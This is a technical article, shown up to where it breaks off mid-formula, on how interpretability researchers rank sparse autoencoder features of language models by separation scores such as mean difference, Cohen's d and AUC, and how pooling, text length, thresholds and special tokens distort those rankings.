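# Ranking a language model's internal features by how well they separate two classes of text: metrics and their failure modes

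## How features are ranked for telling two sets of texts apart

Interpretability research studies, among other things, which of a neural network's internal quantities, or features, correspond to something a person could name, such as a topic or a tone. A common way to find such features is to collect texts that have some property and texts that lack it, run a language model on both sets, and check which features behave differently. A formula turns each feature's behaviour on the two sets into a single number, called a separation score. The researcher then sorts the features by score and studies the ones at the top.

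### From text to features

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The sequence passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The list is often a few thousand numbers long and encodes the information computed so far about the token and its context. Inspecting the activations one at a time rarely helps, because a single position in the list tends to respond to several unrelated things.

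A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite these activations in more readable units. It has two parts, an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here x is the activation vector for one token, and f(x) is a much longer list with one value per feature. The function σ sets most of those values to zero. Each feature owns one column of the decoder matrix, which is a direction in the space of activations, and the decoder adds up these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. Training adjusts the matrices until the result x̂ comes close to the original x. If a feature that responds to dogs has the value 3 on some token and every other feature is at zero, the reconstruction is three times the dog direction plus a constant. (Many papers call these units "latents",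 to keep them apart from the concepts that the language model itself may or may not use.)

An SAE has far more features than the activation vector has entries. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) explain that an SAE must be very large to recover all the relevant concepts because a language model learns so many. They trained an SAE with 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4. Most work since has used smaller ones. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, with about 16,000 to a million features each.

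Size alone would achieve little. With more features than dimensions there are endlessly many ways to rebuild the same vector, and nothing would push any one feature towards a recognisable meaning. Training therefore also limits how many features can be active at once. Early SAEs did this with a penalty on the sum of the feature values. Gao and colleagues instead kept only the k largest values on each token and set the rest to zero. The Gemma SAEs zero out every value below a threshold, which training sets separately for each feature, and in its basic form their training objective is

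$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second counts the active features. McDougall and colleagues also use a variant that pulls this count towards a chosen target. None of this guarantees that the features mean anything. As Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely wide SAE with a single active feature per token could rebuild every activation perfectly and be of no interest at all.

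The target number of active features per token is low. The download page for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the part of the collection that covers one mid-sized Gemma 3 model, lists 10 to 20 for the sparsest setting. At the upper figure, an SAE with 16,384 features has 20 / 16,384 ≈ 0.12% of them active on each token, so the average feature is active on about one token in 820. A text of 64 tokens would have 64 × 20 = 1,280 activations. Even if each came from a different feature, more than 92% of the features would be inactive on the entire text.

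Researchers disagree about how sparse an SAE should be. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) estimates that the correct number for one layer of the small model Gemma-2-2b is around 200 to 250 active features per token, and finds that most open-source SAEs have fewer than 100. If that estimate is right, some of the inactivity in SAE features comes from how people train SAEs and tells us little about the language model.

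Features also vary widely around the average. Most features in the Gemma SAEs fire rarely, but some fire often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes one feature that fires at the beginnings of sentences and another that fires at the beginnings of paragraphs. A sentence-start feature will be active somewhere in almost any text. Other features, called dead features, never fire. In tests without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of an SAE's features die during training.

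### The ranking procedure

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, used the usual method to collect candidate "reasoning features", which they then tried to debunk. Their set-up shows the steps of that method.

1. Collect two labelled sets. The positive class consisted of texts that work through a problem step by step: solutions to hard mathematics problems in one version of the experiment, answers to general questions in another. The negative class was general web text from the Pile, a large public collection. They drew 1,000 texts from each source and cut them into pieces of 64 tokens.
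2. Run the model. Each text went through an open-weight language model, and the activations at one layer went on into an SAE. Depending on the model, the SAE had 16,384, 32,768 or 65,536 features.
3. Reduce each feature to one number per text. With 16,384 features and 2,000 texts of 64 tokens, step 2 yields 16,384 × 2,000 × 64 ≈ 2.1 billion values, nearly all of them zero. Pooling, here by taking the maximum over the tokens of a text, leaves about 33 million.
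4. Score every feature by how far its values on the positive texts differ from its values on the negative texts.
5. Sort the features and keep the top k. Ma and colleagues kept 100.
6. Interpret the survivors, by looking at the texts and tokens on which each is most active and describing what they have in common.

Researchers now usually have another language model do the last step, labeling the features. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used labels from a model that was given ten phrases that activate the feature and ten that do not, and wrote a short description of what set the first ten apart.

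The details vary between teams. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked only at the last token of each text and ranked features by the absolute difference between the class means, so a feature that fires mainly on the negative texts can also rank at the top. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) uses the sorted list as a starting point. It filters out noisy features, puts the rest on a common scale and keeps between 16 and 256 of them. It then fits a series of classifiers to those features and ranks each one by its median position across the fits. Rankings can also use more than the labels. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranks features by metrics that draw on a classifier's predictions and errors on the texts that activate them.

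The procedure uses the class labels only at step 4. The SAE learned its features without them and may not have learned one that matches the property in question, but the procedure still returns 100 top-ranked features.

This makes the interpretation step important. One task that Kantamneni and colleagues studied was detecting whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". They took the eight features with the largest mean difference, had one language model describe them, and had a second rank the descriptions by relevance. The most relevant feature responded to mentions of living rooms, while the least relevant of the eight responded to objects and materials from scientific experiments.

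### Uses of a ranked list

The most ambitious use of a ranking is to explain how the model represents a concept, in the hope that a top feature is that representation. Ma and colleagues cite Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), who studied features tied to whether a model is familiar with a person or thing. These features can affect whether the model declines a question or makes up an answer.

Classifying text is a more modest goal, since the features only have to sort new texts correctly. Kantamneni and colleagues built classifiers from top-ranked features on 113 labelled datasets and found that they did not consistently outperform classifiers that use the model's raw activations.

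Steering changes a model's output by adding a feature's direction to the model's activations while it generates text. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) selects features for steering by subtracting each feature's mean activation on general text from its mean activation on text about the target topic.

Other researchers use the features to study the texts rather than the model. The features serve as a large set of ready-made labels for describing how two datasets differ, and the model that supplies them need not have written any of the texts. Jiang and colleagues used features from a Llama model to compare different chatbots' responses to the same prompts, and found that xAI's Grok-4 clarified ambiguities more often than nine other models did.

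### Four example features

Because most features are at zero most of the time, we can learn a lot about them without looking at how strongly they fire. An on/off feature is counted only as active or silent on each text. We describe it by its firing rate on positive texts, p₁, and its firing rate on negative texts, p₀. Here are four invented on/off features, each measured on 1,000 texts per class.

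| Feature | p₁ | p₀ | Positive texts with the feature active | Negative texts with the feature active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 90% | 60% | 900 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 |
| Medium | 40% | 10% | 400 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Narrow | 10% | 0% | 100 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Rare | 0.5% | 0% | 5 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |

A third number, prevalence, is the share of texts that are positive, so it describes the texts rather than the feature. It is 50% in this sample because the sample contains equal numbers of each class by design, and it may be very different elsewhere. Firing rates do not depend on prevalence, since each is a share within one class, but the mixture of texts on which a feature fires does. Suppose the property occurs in 1% of texts, so that 100,000 new texts include 1,000 positive and 99,000 negative ones. If the firing rates hold, Broad will be active on 900 positive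 texts and 0.6 × 99,000 = 59,400 negative ones. Medium will be active on 400 positive texts and 9,900 negative ones. Narrow will be active on 100 positive texts and no negative ones, provided that its rate of zero holds across 99,000 negative texts instead of 1,000. Rare will be active on five positive texts.

The common scores rank features in different orders, and no single order seems likely to suit every use.

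The better feature for classification depends on which mistakes matter more. Broad suits someone who has to find nearly every positive text and can have people check the texts it flags, because it discards about 40% of the pile and loses only a tenth of the positives. Narrow is better for someone who acts on each flagged text without checking. The choice also depends on whether the classifier can combine features. Ten features like Narrow, each active on a different tenth of the positive texts, would together catch every positive text without a false alarm, but ten features that fire on the same texts as Broad would do no better than Broad alone. Scoring features one at a time therefore can't show when a feature that is mediocre by itself would be valuable in combination with others.

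Rare is close to useless for comparing two datasets. A property found in five texts out of a thousand is seldom what anyone means by the difference between two datasets, even if it never appears in the other one. Broad and Medium each differ by hundreds of texts between the datasets and would make better main findings, although a reader might find it odd to hear that a dataset stands out for something that 60% of the other dataset also has.

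Steering is different because the researcher adds the feature's direction whether or not the feature would have fired on its own, so a low firing rate is not in itself a disadvantage. Rare could be the most effective of the four features for steering, or it could do nothing, and the table doesn't show which.

The table is least informative for explaining a concept. If the positive texts are recipes, Broad might respond to instructions of any kind and Narrow only to baking, in which case neither is a recipe feature. A large SAE is likely to have features like Narrow because of "feature splitting", in which a general feature in a small SAE breaks up into several more specific ones in a wider SAE. McDougall and colleagues list this among their open problems. Medium seems the best candidate because it fires fairly often on recipes and rarely on other texts, but a feature that responds to the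 word "tablespoon" could have the same two firing rates.

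## Turning token activations into one score per text

The maximum is only one way to pool a feature's token values into a single number per text. With f_t as the feature's value on token t of a text with n tokens, the common pooling rules are

$$\text{maximum: } \max_t f_t \qquad \text{mean: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} f_t \qquad \text{last token: } f_n$$

The method for combining token activations into one score can reverse a ranking. For example, in a 64-token text, an invented feature called Keyword has the value 20 on one token and zero on the rest. A second invented feature, Tone, has the value 2 on 32 tokens.

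| Pooling rule | Keyword | Tone |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 20 | 2 |
| Mean | 20 / 64 ≈ 0.31 | 64 / 64 = 1 |
| Last token | 0, unless the keyword comes last | 2 or 0 |

If all the positive texts look like this and both features are inactive on the negative texts, a ranking by difference in means puts Keyword first under maximum pooling and Tone first under mean pooling. In a text of 640 tokens with a single keyword, Keyword's mean falls to 0.03 while its maximum stays at 20. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which averaging dilutes signals active on only a few tokens, while the maximum preserves them but is more sensitive to outliers.

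In these language models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole text. *Follow the Features* (2026), which uses SAE features to choose training examples for instruction-following, uses last-token pooling for this reason. But the last token's activations contain only the information the model has carried forward, which may not include a word from fifty tokens earlier. Sparsity makes this worse, because a feature that is active on one token in 820, the average for the sparsest Gemma setting, would be active on the last token of about one text in a thousand. Last-token rankings therefore favour features that stay active over long stretches and features that respond to common text endings.

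Ma and colleagues chose the maximum because it keeps the most salient activation and is less sensitive to text length and to repetitions of the same cue. The maximum is less sensitive to these than the sum is, but a difference in length between the two classes can still distort the scores.

### How length alone produces a high score

The following calculation uses an invented feature that has nothing to do with the property of interest. It fires on any token with probability 0.1%, independently of all other tokens. The chance that it stays silent for n tokens in a row is 0.999ⁿ, so the share of texts on which it is active is

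$$p(n) = 1 - 0.999^{\,n}, \qquad p(64) \approx 6.2\%, \qquad p(640) \approx 47.3\%$$

Suppose the positive texts are 640 tokens long and the negative texts 64. Treating the feature as on/off gives these scores:

- The frequency ratio, the positive firing rate divided by the negative one, is 0.473 / 0.062 ≈ 7.6.
- The AUC, the probability that a random positive text scores above a random negative one with ties counting half, is 0.5 + (0.473 − 0.062) / 2 ≈ 0.71.
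- Cohen's d, the difference in means divided by the pooled standard deviation, is about 1.05. The variance of an on/off feature is p(1 − p), which is 0.249 for the long texts and 0.058 for the short ones. The pooled standard deviation is √0.154 ≈ 0.39, and 0.411 / 0.39 ≈ 1.05.

These scores would be respectable for a real finding. Ma and colleagues required a d of at least 0.3 and an AUC of at least 0.6, and the average d of their top 100 features ranged from 0.675 to 1.043 across their main experiments. A meaningless feature would have beaten all of those averages if their two classes had differed in length this much, and every other feature with a similar firing pattern would have gotten the same boost.

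Features that fire frequently do even worse on AUC. If a feature is active on every token with a strength that varies at random, its highest value across a 640-token text and a 64-token text is equally likely to fall on any of the 704 tokens. It falls in the longer text with probability 640 / 704 ≈ 91%, so the AUC under maximum pooling is 0.91.

With mean pooling, the 0.1% feature has the same expected average at both lengths, so d should be close to zero, but the AUC barely changes. A long text scores higher than a short one whenever the feature fires only on the long text, which happens in 0.473 × 0.938 ≈ 44.4% of pairs. When the feature fires on the short text, that text nearly always scores higher, because one firing weighs ten times as much in its average. The feature fires on neither text in another 49.4% of pairs, and these ties count as half, which brings the AUC to 0.69. Last-token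 pooling avoids the artefact in this example because it uses one token from each text, whatever the length.

In real text, a feature's activations on different tokens are not independent. A feature for dogs that fires once in a text will probably fire again, and features for longer phrases can stay active for several tokens in a row. The effect on the scores depends on the kind of clustering. The table compares three patterns, each with the feature active on about 0.1% of all tokens. In the second, each token has a 0.01% chance of starting a run of ten active tokens. In the third, the feature fires only in the 2% of texts that are about its topic, on 5% of their tokens.

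| Firing pattern | Active, 64 tokens | Active, 640 tokens | Frequency ratio | AUC | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tokens | 6.2% | 47.3% | 7.6 | 0.71 | 1.05 |
| Runs of ten tokens | 0.64% | 6.2% | 9.7 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Only in texts on one topic | 1.9% | 2.0% | 1.04 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

When a feature fires in runs, the AUC and d shrink because it is silent on most texts of either length, but the frequency ratio rises almost to the ratio of the lengths. The artefact nearly disappears for a topic feature, which usually fires within 64 tokens if the text is on topic and never fires otherwise, however long the text is. A real SAE has features of all these kinds, so no single correction factor would work for all of them, and it is easier to remove the difference in length.

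### Equal chunks and matched lengths

The simplest remedy is to cut all texts to the same length, as Ma and colleagues did with their 64-token pieces. The main text of their paper calls this chunking, but the appendix calls it truncation to at most 64 tokens. The difference matters because truncation keeps only the opening of each text, which in a long mathematical solution may be little more than a restatement of the problem. Truncation also leaves texts shorter than 64 tokens at their original lengths.

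Chunking keeps the rest of the text but creates other problems. If the property appears in only one of the ten chunks of a 640-token text, the other nine are still labeled positive. Running each chunk through the model separately also removes the earlier context, so a feature that responds to contradictions cannot respond to one with something 300 tokens back. A researcher can avoid this by running the full text first and cutting up the activations afterwards. Late chunks then have more context than early ones, so the two classes should contribute chunks from similar positions. Either way, ten chunks of one text provide less evidence than ten separate texts, because the chunks resemble each other.

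Matching the lengths of the texts is gentler. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared pooling rules on passages of 300 to 500 tokens, except for two concepts whose sources consist of short texts. For seven concepts that depend on particular words or constructions, such as hedging, the negative passages were rewrites of the positive ones without the relevant markers, and the two passages in each pair could differ in length by at most 25 tokens. This tighter limit is useful because a feature that fires on each token independently with probability 0.1% would still have a frequency ratio of 39.4% / 25.9% ≈ 1.5 if positive texts had 500 tokens and negative texts had 300, compared with 1.07 for 325 tokens against 300.

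### Comparisons of pooling rules

Most direct comparisons of pooling rules use a model's raw activations, which are rarely zero, so their results apply only loosely to SAE features. Agarwal tested 19 rules on 17 concepts and three models, training a linear classifier on each pooled representation. The best rule reached an average AUC of 0.780, and using only the last token gave 0.764. The gap is small partly because six concepts were so easy that the average AUC on them was above 0.90 under every rule. On concepts of moderate difficulty, the best rule led by 0.04 to 0.11.

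No pooling rule is best for every task. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* scored texts for environmental, social and governance content, and found that the last token worked best for environmental content and the maximum worked best for the other two. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), maximum pooling was worse than the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUC. That experiment fitted its directions at the last token and then applied them to every token, so it mainly shows that researchers should use the same pooling for fitting and scoring. *Follow the Features* did use SAE features, but only to select training data. Models trained on data selected by last token scored 2.24% on one instruction-following benchmark, against 1.96% with mean pooling, and the scores were nearly the same on the other benchmark.

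The most detailed study on SAE features is *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* by Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025). They used existing SAEs for an early, a middle and a late layer of three Gemma 2 models, and summed each feature's values over all tokens of a text. In one variant they first kept only the 20 or 50 strongest features on each token. In another they binarised the sums, setting each to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise. They then trained a logistic regression on all the features and tested it by five-fold cross-validation, mainly on safety tasks such as detecting toxic language and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards.

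Binarising the full sums worked about as well as the best alternative. Keeping the strongest 50 features per token sometimes did slightly better if the values weren't binarised, but it required more computation. SAE features reached F1 scores above 0.8, and the larger models averaged above 0.85. (F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are positive with the share of positive texts that the classifier flags.) For toxicity detection in several languages, Gallifant and colleagues give ranges of 0.85 to 0.90 for binarised features, 0.80 to 0.85 for the model's raw activations and 0.75 to 0.80 for a small set of features chosen by mean difference.

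So throwing away a feature's strength seems to cost a classifier little, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to work with on/off features. The advantage over raw activations is less convincing. The raw-activation baseline used only the last token while the SAE features came from every token, so some of the gain may be due to pooling. It is also small in places: one table of toxicity results for the 9-billion-parameter base model has 0.794 against 0.792 at the middle layer, and raw activations ahead at the early layer. And since the study never tried the maximum over tokens or ranked features by their individual on/off scores, it can't settle which pooling rule gives the best ranking. (What the paper calls "max pooling" is the selection of the strongest features on each token.)

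For each concept in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) pooled every SAE feature by its maximum over each of 144 labelled training texts, then selected the feature with the highest AUC. Their results section instead describes averaging the token scores, so it is unclear which rule produced the published detection figures. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive responses and the Gemma model under study wrote the negative ones. If one model writes longer responses, taking the maximum carries that length difference into the features' scores.

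### Choosing an activation threshold

The natural threshold for counting an SAE feature as active is zero, since most of its values are exactly zero. At that threshold, the maximum, mean and sum give the same result. Feature values in these SAEs are never negative, so all three are above zero exactly when the feature fires on at least one token.

With a threshold above zero, the rules can give different results. Ten tokens with a value of 0.15 add up to 1.5 and pass the threshold of 1 that Gallifant and colleagues applied to sums, although no single token comes near it. Long texts therefore pass more easily when activations are summed. The effect of a fixed threshold also depends on the scale of an SAE's activations. For one layer of Gemma 3, Ma and colleagues report that their top features had a mean activation of 558 and a median of 144 on reasoning text. On that scale a threshold of 1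 is practically zero, while in an SAE with much smaller values it could set most features to zero.

Ma and colleagues adapted the threshold to each feature when they computed frequency ratios:

$$\tau = \max(0.5\,\sigma_{\text{baseline}},\ 0.01)$$

σ_baseline is presumably the standard deviation of the feature's pooled values on the non-reasoning texts. If a feature never fires on those texts, σ_baseline is zero and the threshold drops to 0.01, so nearly any activity on the reasoning texts counts. If a feature has the same strength A whenever it fires, the standard deviation is at most A/2 and the threshold at most A/4, so every firing counts.

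When a feature usually fires weakly and occasionally very strongly, the rare extreme values can raise the adaptive threshold enough to hide a difference between the classes. Suppose a feature's maximum is 0 on 90% of negative texts, 10 on 9% and 300 on 1%. The standard deviation is about 30 and the adaptive threshold about 15. On positive texts, the maximum is 10 in 30% of cases and 300 in 1%. With a threshold of zero, the feature is active on 31% of positive texts and 10% of negative ones, a ratio of 3.1. With the adaptive threshold, it is active on 1% of each, a ratio of 1. Ignoring the weak firings may be right if they are noise, but not if they carry the concept, so it is worth ranking features at more than one threshold and reading some of the texts whose maximum falls between the thresholds.

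### Special tokens

Some extreme values come from tokens added to the original text. Many models expect a start-of-text token before the first word, and chat models wrap each message in template markers. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that several Gemma models produce enormous activations when the input includes the start token. In the Gemma 2 models tested, these disappeared when the token was left out. The paper measured the model's raw activations, but an SAE takes these as input, so a feature can have an enormous value too.

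Under maximum pooling, the start token hides useful features. Nothing comes before it, so its activations are identical in every text. If a feature has the value 3,000 on the start token and never more than 50 on real words, its maximum is 3,000 for every text in both classes, and its AUC is exactly 0.5 however well its activations on the real words separate the classes. Template markers can make uninformative features look useful. If the positive texts are chatbot conversations in their template and the negative texts are plain web pages, a feature that fires on a marker is active in every positive text and no negative text, so its AUC is 1.

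Pooling should skip these positions, but their tokens should stay in the model's input. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) found that removing the start token from a model trained with it raised validation loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Models trained without a start token still directed much of their attention to whichever token came first, so for those models it is safest to exclude the first token of every chunk from pooling too.

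## Mean differences and Cohen's d

Once pooling has given every text one value per feature, the simplest score is the difference between the feature's average on the positive texts, ā₁, and its average on the negative texts, ā₀:

$$\Delta = \bar{a}_1 - \bar{a}_0$$

Ranking by absolute difference, as Kantamneni and colleagues did, predates most work on SAEs. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched for single neurons in a model's layers that respond to properties such as the language of a text. They list the mean difference as one natural way to score neurons, along with the mutual information between a neuron and the labels and the size of the neuron's weight in a classifier. In their experiments, they used the mean difference as a fast first filter, then made the final choice with slower methods.

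Kantamneni and colleagues also used it as a filter, training a classifier on only the top 16 or 128 features. To find the best single feature for a dataset, they tested a one-feature classifier on each of the top 128 instead of taking the top-ranked one. The ranking can be rough if it is only used as a filter, as long as the good features are kept, but someone who reads only the top ten needs the order to be right.

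The trouble with the order is that it depends on how strongly features fire. If a feature has the same value A whenever it is active, its averages are Ap₁ and Ap₀, so

$$\Delta = A\,(p_1 - p_0)$$

With A = 10, Medium has a mean difference of 10 × 0.3 = 3. Narrow would have a mean difference of 10 × 0.1 = 1 at the same strength, but 10 if it fired at 100. A dense feature can also reach 10. For example, it could be active on every text, average 510 on positive texts and 500 on negative ones, and have a standard deviation of 200 in both classes. Its activations in the two classes would overlap almost completely, but it would still rank well above Medium by mean difference.

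For some purposes, a ranking should account for how strongly a feature activates. If every decoder direction has length 1, a feature's value is the distance by which it moves the SAE's reconstruction. With mean or last-token pooling, Δ is then the feature's contribution to the difference between the two classes' average reconstructions, which makes it a sensible quantity for steering. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) includes a baseline that keeps the features with the largest and smallest mean differences and adds up their decoder directions, weighted by those differences.

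### Dividing by the spread

Written out in full, Cohen's d is

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_1 - \bar{a}_0}{s_{\text{pooled}}}, \qquad s_{\text{pooled}}^2 = \frac{n_1 s_1^2 + n_0 s_0^2}{n_1 + n_0}$$

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative texts, and s₁² and s₀² are the variances of the feature's values within each class. Cohen's d is the distance between the two class averages, measured in standard deviations. For the dense feature above, d is 10 / 200 = 0.05. Doubling a feature's values doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so d stays the same. Ma and colleagues, who made d their main ranking score, cite this scale invariance.

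Several slightly different formulas are called Cohen's d. *When Effect Sizes Disagree* (McGrath and Meyer, 2006) uses d only for the version above and g for the version that divides the pooled sum of squares by n₁ + n₀ − 2. Ma and colleagues computed what that paper calls g. With 2,000 texts, d and g differ by 0.05%.

Because d ignores a feature's scale, it can be large even when the feature's value barely changes between classes. Suppose a feature is active on every text, averages 10.2 on positive texts and 10.0 on negative ones, and has a standard deviation of 0.1. Its d is 2, although its average differs by only 2%. The same problem arises in genetics, where researchers rank thousands of genes by how well each one separates two groups of cells. In *scoreMarkers*, the documentation for a gene-ranking tool, Lun (2024) warns that genes with low variance can rank highly because of a modest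 change. To correct for this, the tool subtracts a minimum difference from the observed one before dividing. If we require a difference of at least 0.5, our feature's score becomes (0.2 − 0.5) / 0.1 = −3, and it drops out of the ranking.

People often call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed these labels for the behavioural sciences, and McGrath and Meyer cite his 1988 book for them. Ma and colleagues used the same numbers as cut-offs when they measured how far inserting words into texts raised a feature's values.

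The labels are a poor guide to how useful a feature is when the property is rare. McGrath and Meyer calculate that a d of 0.8 corresponds to a correlation of 0.37 between the measurement and the class when the classes are the same size, but only 0.11 when one class makes up 2% of the total. By their formula, reaching a correlation of 0.37 with that 2% class would require a d of about 2.9. MRC CBU's *Cohen's d adjusted for base rates*, a statistics page from a Cambridge research unit, repeats their suggestion to raise all three cut-offs as the groups' real-world sizes become more unequal.

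### Cohen's d for on/off features

For an on/off feature, recorded as 1 or 0, the average within a class is the firing rate p and the variance is p(1 − p). With equal classes, d is therefore

$$d = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{\sqrt{\dfrac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_0(1-p_0)}{2}}}$$

For Broad this is 0.3 / √((0.09 + 0.24) / 2) = 0.3 / 0.406 ≈ 0.74. Medium also scores 0.74, because the two features have the same error rates with the classes swapped. Broad misses 10% of positive texts and activates on 60% of negative ones, while Medium misses 60% of positive texts and activates on 10% of negative ones. When the classes are equal in size, d therefore doesn't distinguish a feature that misses few positive texts from one that activates on few negative texts.

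Narrow scores 0.1 / √(0.09 / 2) ≈ 0.47, and Rare scores 0.10. Neither feature ever fires on a negative text, so it may seem odd that they come last. When p₀ is zero, the formula simplifies to

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{2\,p_1}{1 - p_1}}$$

so the score depends only on how many positive texts the feature finds. Narrow is silent on 90% of them. Those texts hold down its average, and they also count as spread, because they lie far from the 10% on which it fires. An on/off feature that is active on 62% of positive texts and 39% of negative ones also has a d of 0.47. Few people who had to act on single texts would consider the two equally good.

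Cohen's labels also fit sparse features poorly. By the simplified formula, a feature that never fires on negative texts has to fire on 2% of positive texts to count as small, 11% to count as medium and 24% to count as large. A feature for one specific kind of recipe could detect it perfectly and still rate no higher than "small". However, d penalizes rare features less than the raw difference does. If Narrow and Rare activate equally strongly, Narrow's mean difference is 20 times Rare's, but its d is only 4.7 times as high.

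### Unequal class sizes

These scores assume equal classes, but people who study rare behaviour often have a few positive texts and thousands of negative ones, and Kantamneni and colleagues varied the positive share from 5% to 95% to imitate such conditions. In the pooled variance, each class counts in proportion to its size. If a share π of the sample is positive, an on/off feature has

$$s_{\text{pooled}}^2 = \pi\,p_1(1-p_1) + (1-\pi)\,p_0(1-p_0)$$

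With 100 positive and 9,900 negative texts, Narrow's pooled variance is 0.01 × 0.09 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.0009. Its square root is 0.03, so d = 0.1 / 0.03 ≈ 3.33. With the class sizes reversed, the feature fires at the same rate within each class, but the variance rises to 0.99 × 0.09 = 0.0891 and d falls to 0.34.

| Feature | Equal classes | 100 positive, 9,900 negative | 9,900 positive, 100 negative |
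|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Medium | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Narrow | 0.47 | 3.33 | 0.34 |
| Rare | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.07 |

Broad and Medium no longer tie. Broad varies most on negative texts, where it fires 60% of the time, so a larger negative class lowers its score and puts Medium ahead. Medium varies most on positive texts, so Broad leads when the positive class is larger. Narrow moves from third place to first, overtaking Medium, once positive texts make up less than about 14% of the sample.

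The entry of 0.71 for Rare has a worse problem, because a rate of 0.5% would mean half a text out of 100. In an actual sample, Rare would usually be active on either one positive text or none, and none gives a d of zero. One hit among the 100 positive texts and none among the 9,900 negative texts gives 0.01 / √(0.01 × 0.0099) ≈ 1.0, slightly more than Medium gets for finding 40 of the 100. With 1,000 texts in each class, a single hit would give a d of only 0.04.

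McGrath and Meyer describe d as insensitive to the relative sizes of the groups, which appears to contradict the table. But their formulas assume that both groups have the same variance, in which case the weighting of the average makes no difference. An on/off feature meets that assumption only if its two firing rates are equal or add up to 100%. A feature that is silent on one class and active on part of the other violates it about as badly as possible, because its variance on the silent class is zero. A guide to gene-expression software hosted by NCHC, a Taiwanese computing centre, warns of a similar problem, in which groups of cells where a gene is silent shrink the estimated variance towards zero, so the gene isn't penalised for high variance in other groups.

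### Other ways to measure the spread

The easiest remedy is to average the two variances without weighting them by class size, which means using the equal-class formula whatever the sizes are. Lun's gene-ranking tool does this to avoid an "unpleasant asymmetry" that depends on the larger group's variance. Narrow then has a d of 0.47 in all three columns of the table, and a single hit among 100 positive texts scores 0.14 instead of 1.0. This seems the better default for ranking features, because class sizes usually reflect how someone collected the texts, not the features themselves. With only 100 positive texts, p₁ is still a rough estimate.

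Glass's delta divides by the standard deviation of the control group alone, here the negative texts. It is meant to measure how unusual the positive texts are compared with ordinary text. McGrath and Meyer leave it out of their comparison because statisticians generally consider it inferior, and sparse features illustrate one of its weaknesses. Medium scores 0.3 / 0.3 = 1.00 and Broad scores 0.3 / 0.49 ≈ 0.61, but Narrow and Rare have no spread on negative texts, so their scores are infinite. Every feature that fires on one positive text and nowhere else would tie with them for first place. If Narrow fired on a single negative text out of 1,000, its score would drop from infinity to 3.1, while its equal-class d would drop only from 0.47 to 0.46.

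Changing the denominator does nothing about a deeper ambiguity in the numerator. A feature's average can be higher on positive texts because the feature fires on more of them or because it fires more strongly. With m₁ and m₀ as its average values on the positive and negative texts where it is active, the mean difference splits exactly into two terms:

$$\Delta = (p_1 - p_0)\,\frac{m_1 + m_0}{2} \;+\; (m_1 - m_0)\,\frac{p_1 + p_0}{2}$$

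If Medium has a value of 10 whenever it is active, its difference of 3 comes entirely from the first term. Another feature could be active on 30% of the texts in both classes, with a value of 15 on positive texts and 5 on negative ones. Its difference is also 3, but comes entirely from the second term. This feature would look useless if we only recorded whether it was active.

A two-part model estimates these effects separately. One part, such as a logistic regression, estimates how the class changes the chance that the feature is active, and the other estimates how the class changes its strength on the texts where it is active. MAST, a method from gene-expression research, is a model of this kind. Bioconductor's *Marker detection, redux*, a chapter in a handbook for genetics software, mentions MAST as a possible complement to simpler tests, but describes the simpler tests as preferable for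 routine work because they need less set-up and weaker assumptions.

The same chapter shows how a ranking that uses only the on/off part can go wrong. The gene GCG is a known marker of alpha cells in the pancreas, but in the dataset shown, almost every other cell expresses it too. A score based on the share of cells with any expression would rank it low. The same could happen to dense SAE features. For sparse features, there may be too little data to estimate the strength part. Narrow never fires on a negative text, so its m₀ is undefined, and Rare's m₁ would be based on five texts. A practical compromise is to list both firing rates and both average strengths next to the score used for ranking.

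### The SDCV score

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, introduced another score as part of a steering method called SDCV. The method runs equal numbers of positive and negative samples through an SAE, multiplies the values of the top-ranked features by a factor between 10 and 100, and rebuilds the model's activations from the result. A steering direction computed from these altered activations should then contain less noise from irrelevant features. The method ranks features by

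$$s = \frac{|\bar{a}_1 - \bar{a}_0|}{s_1^2 + s_0^2}$$

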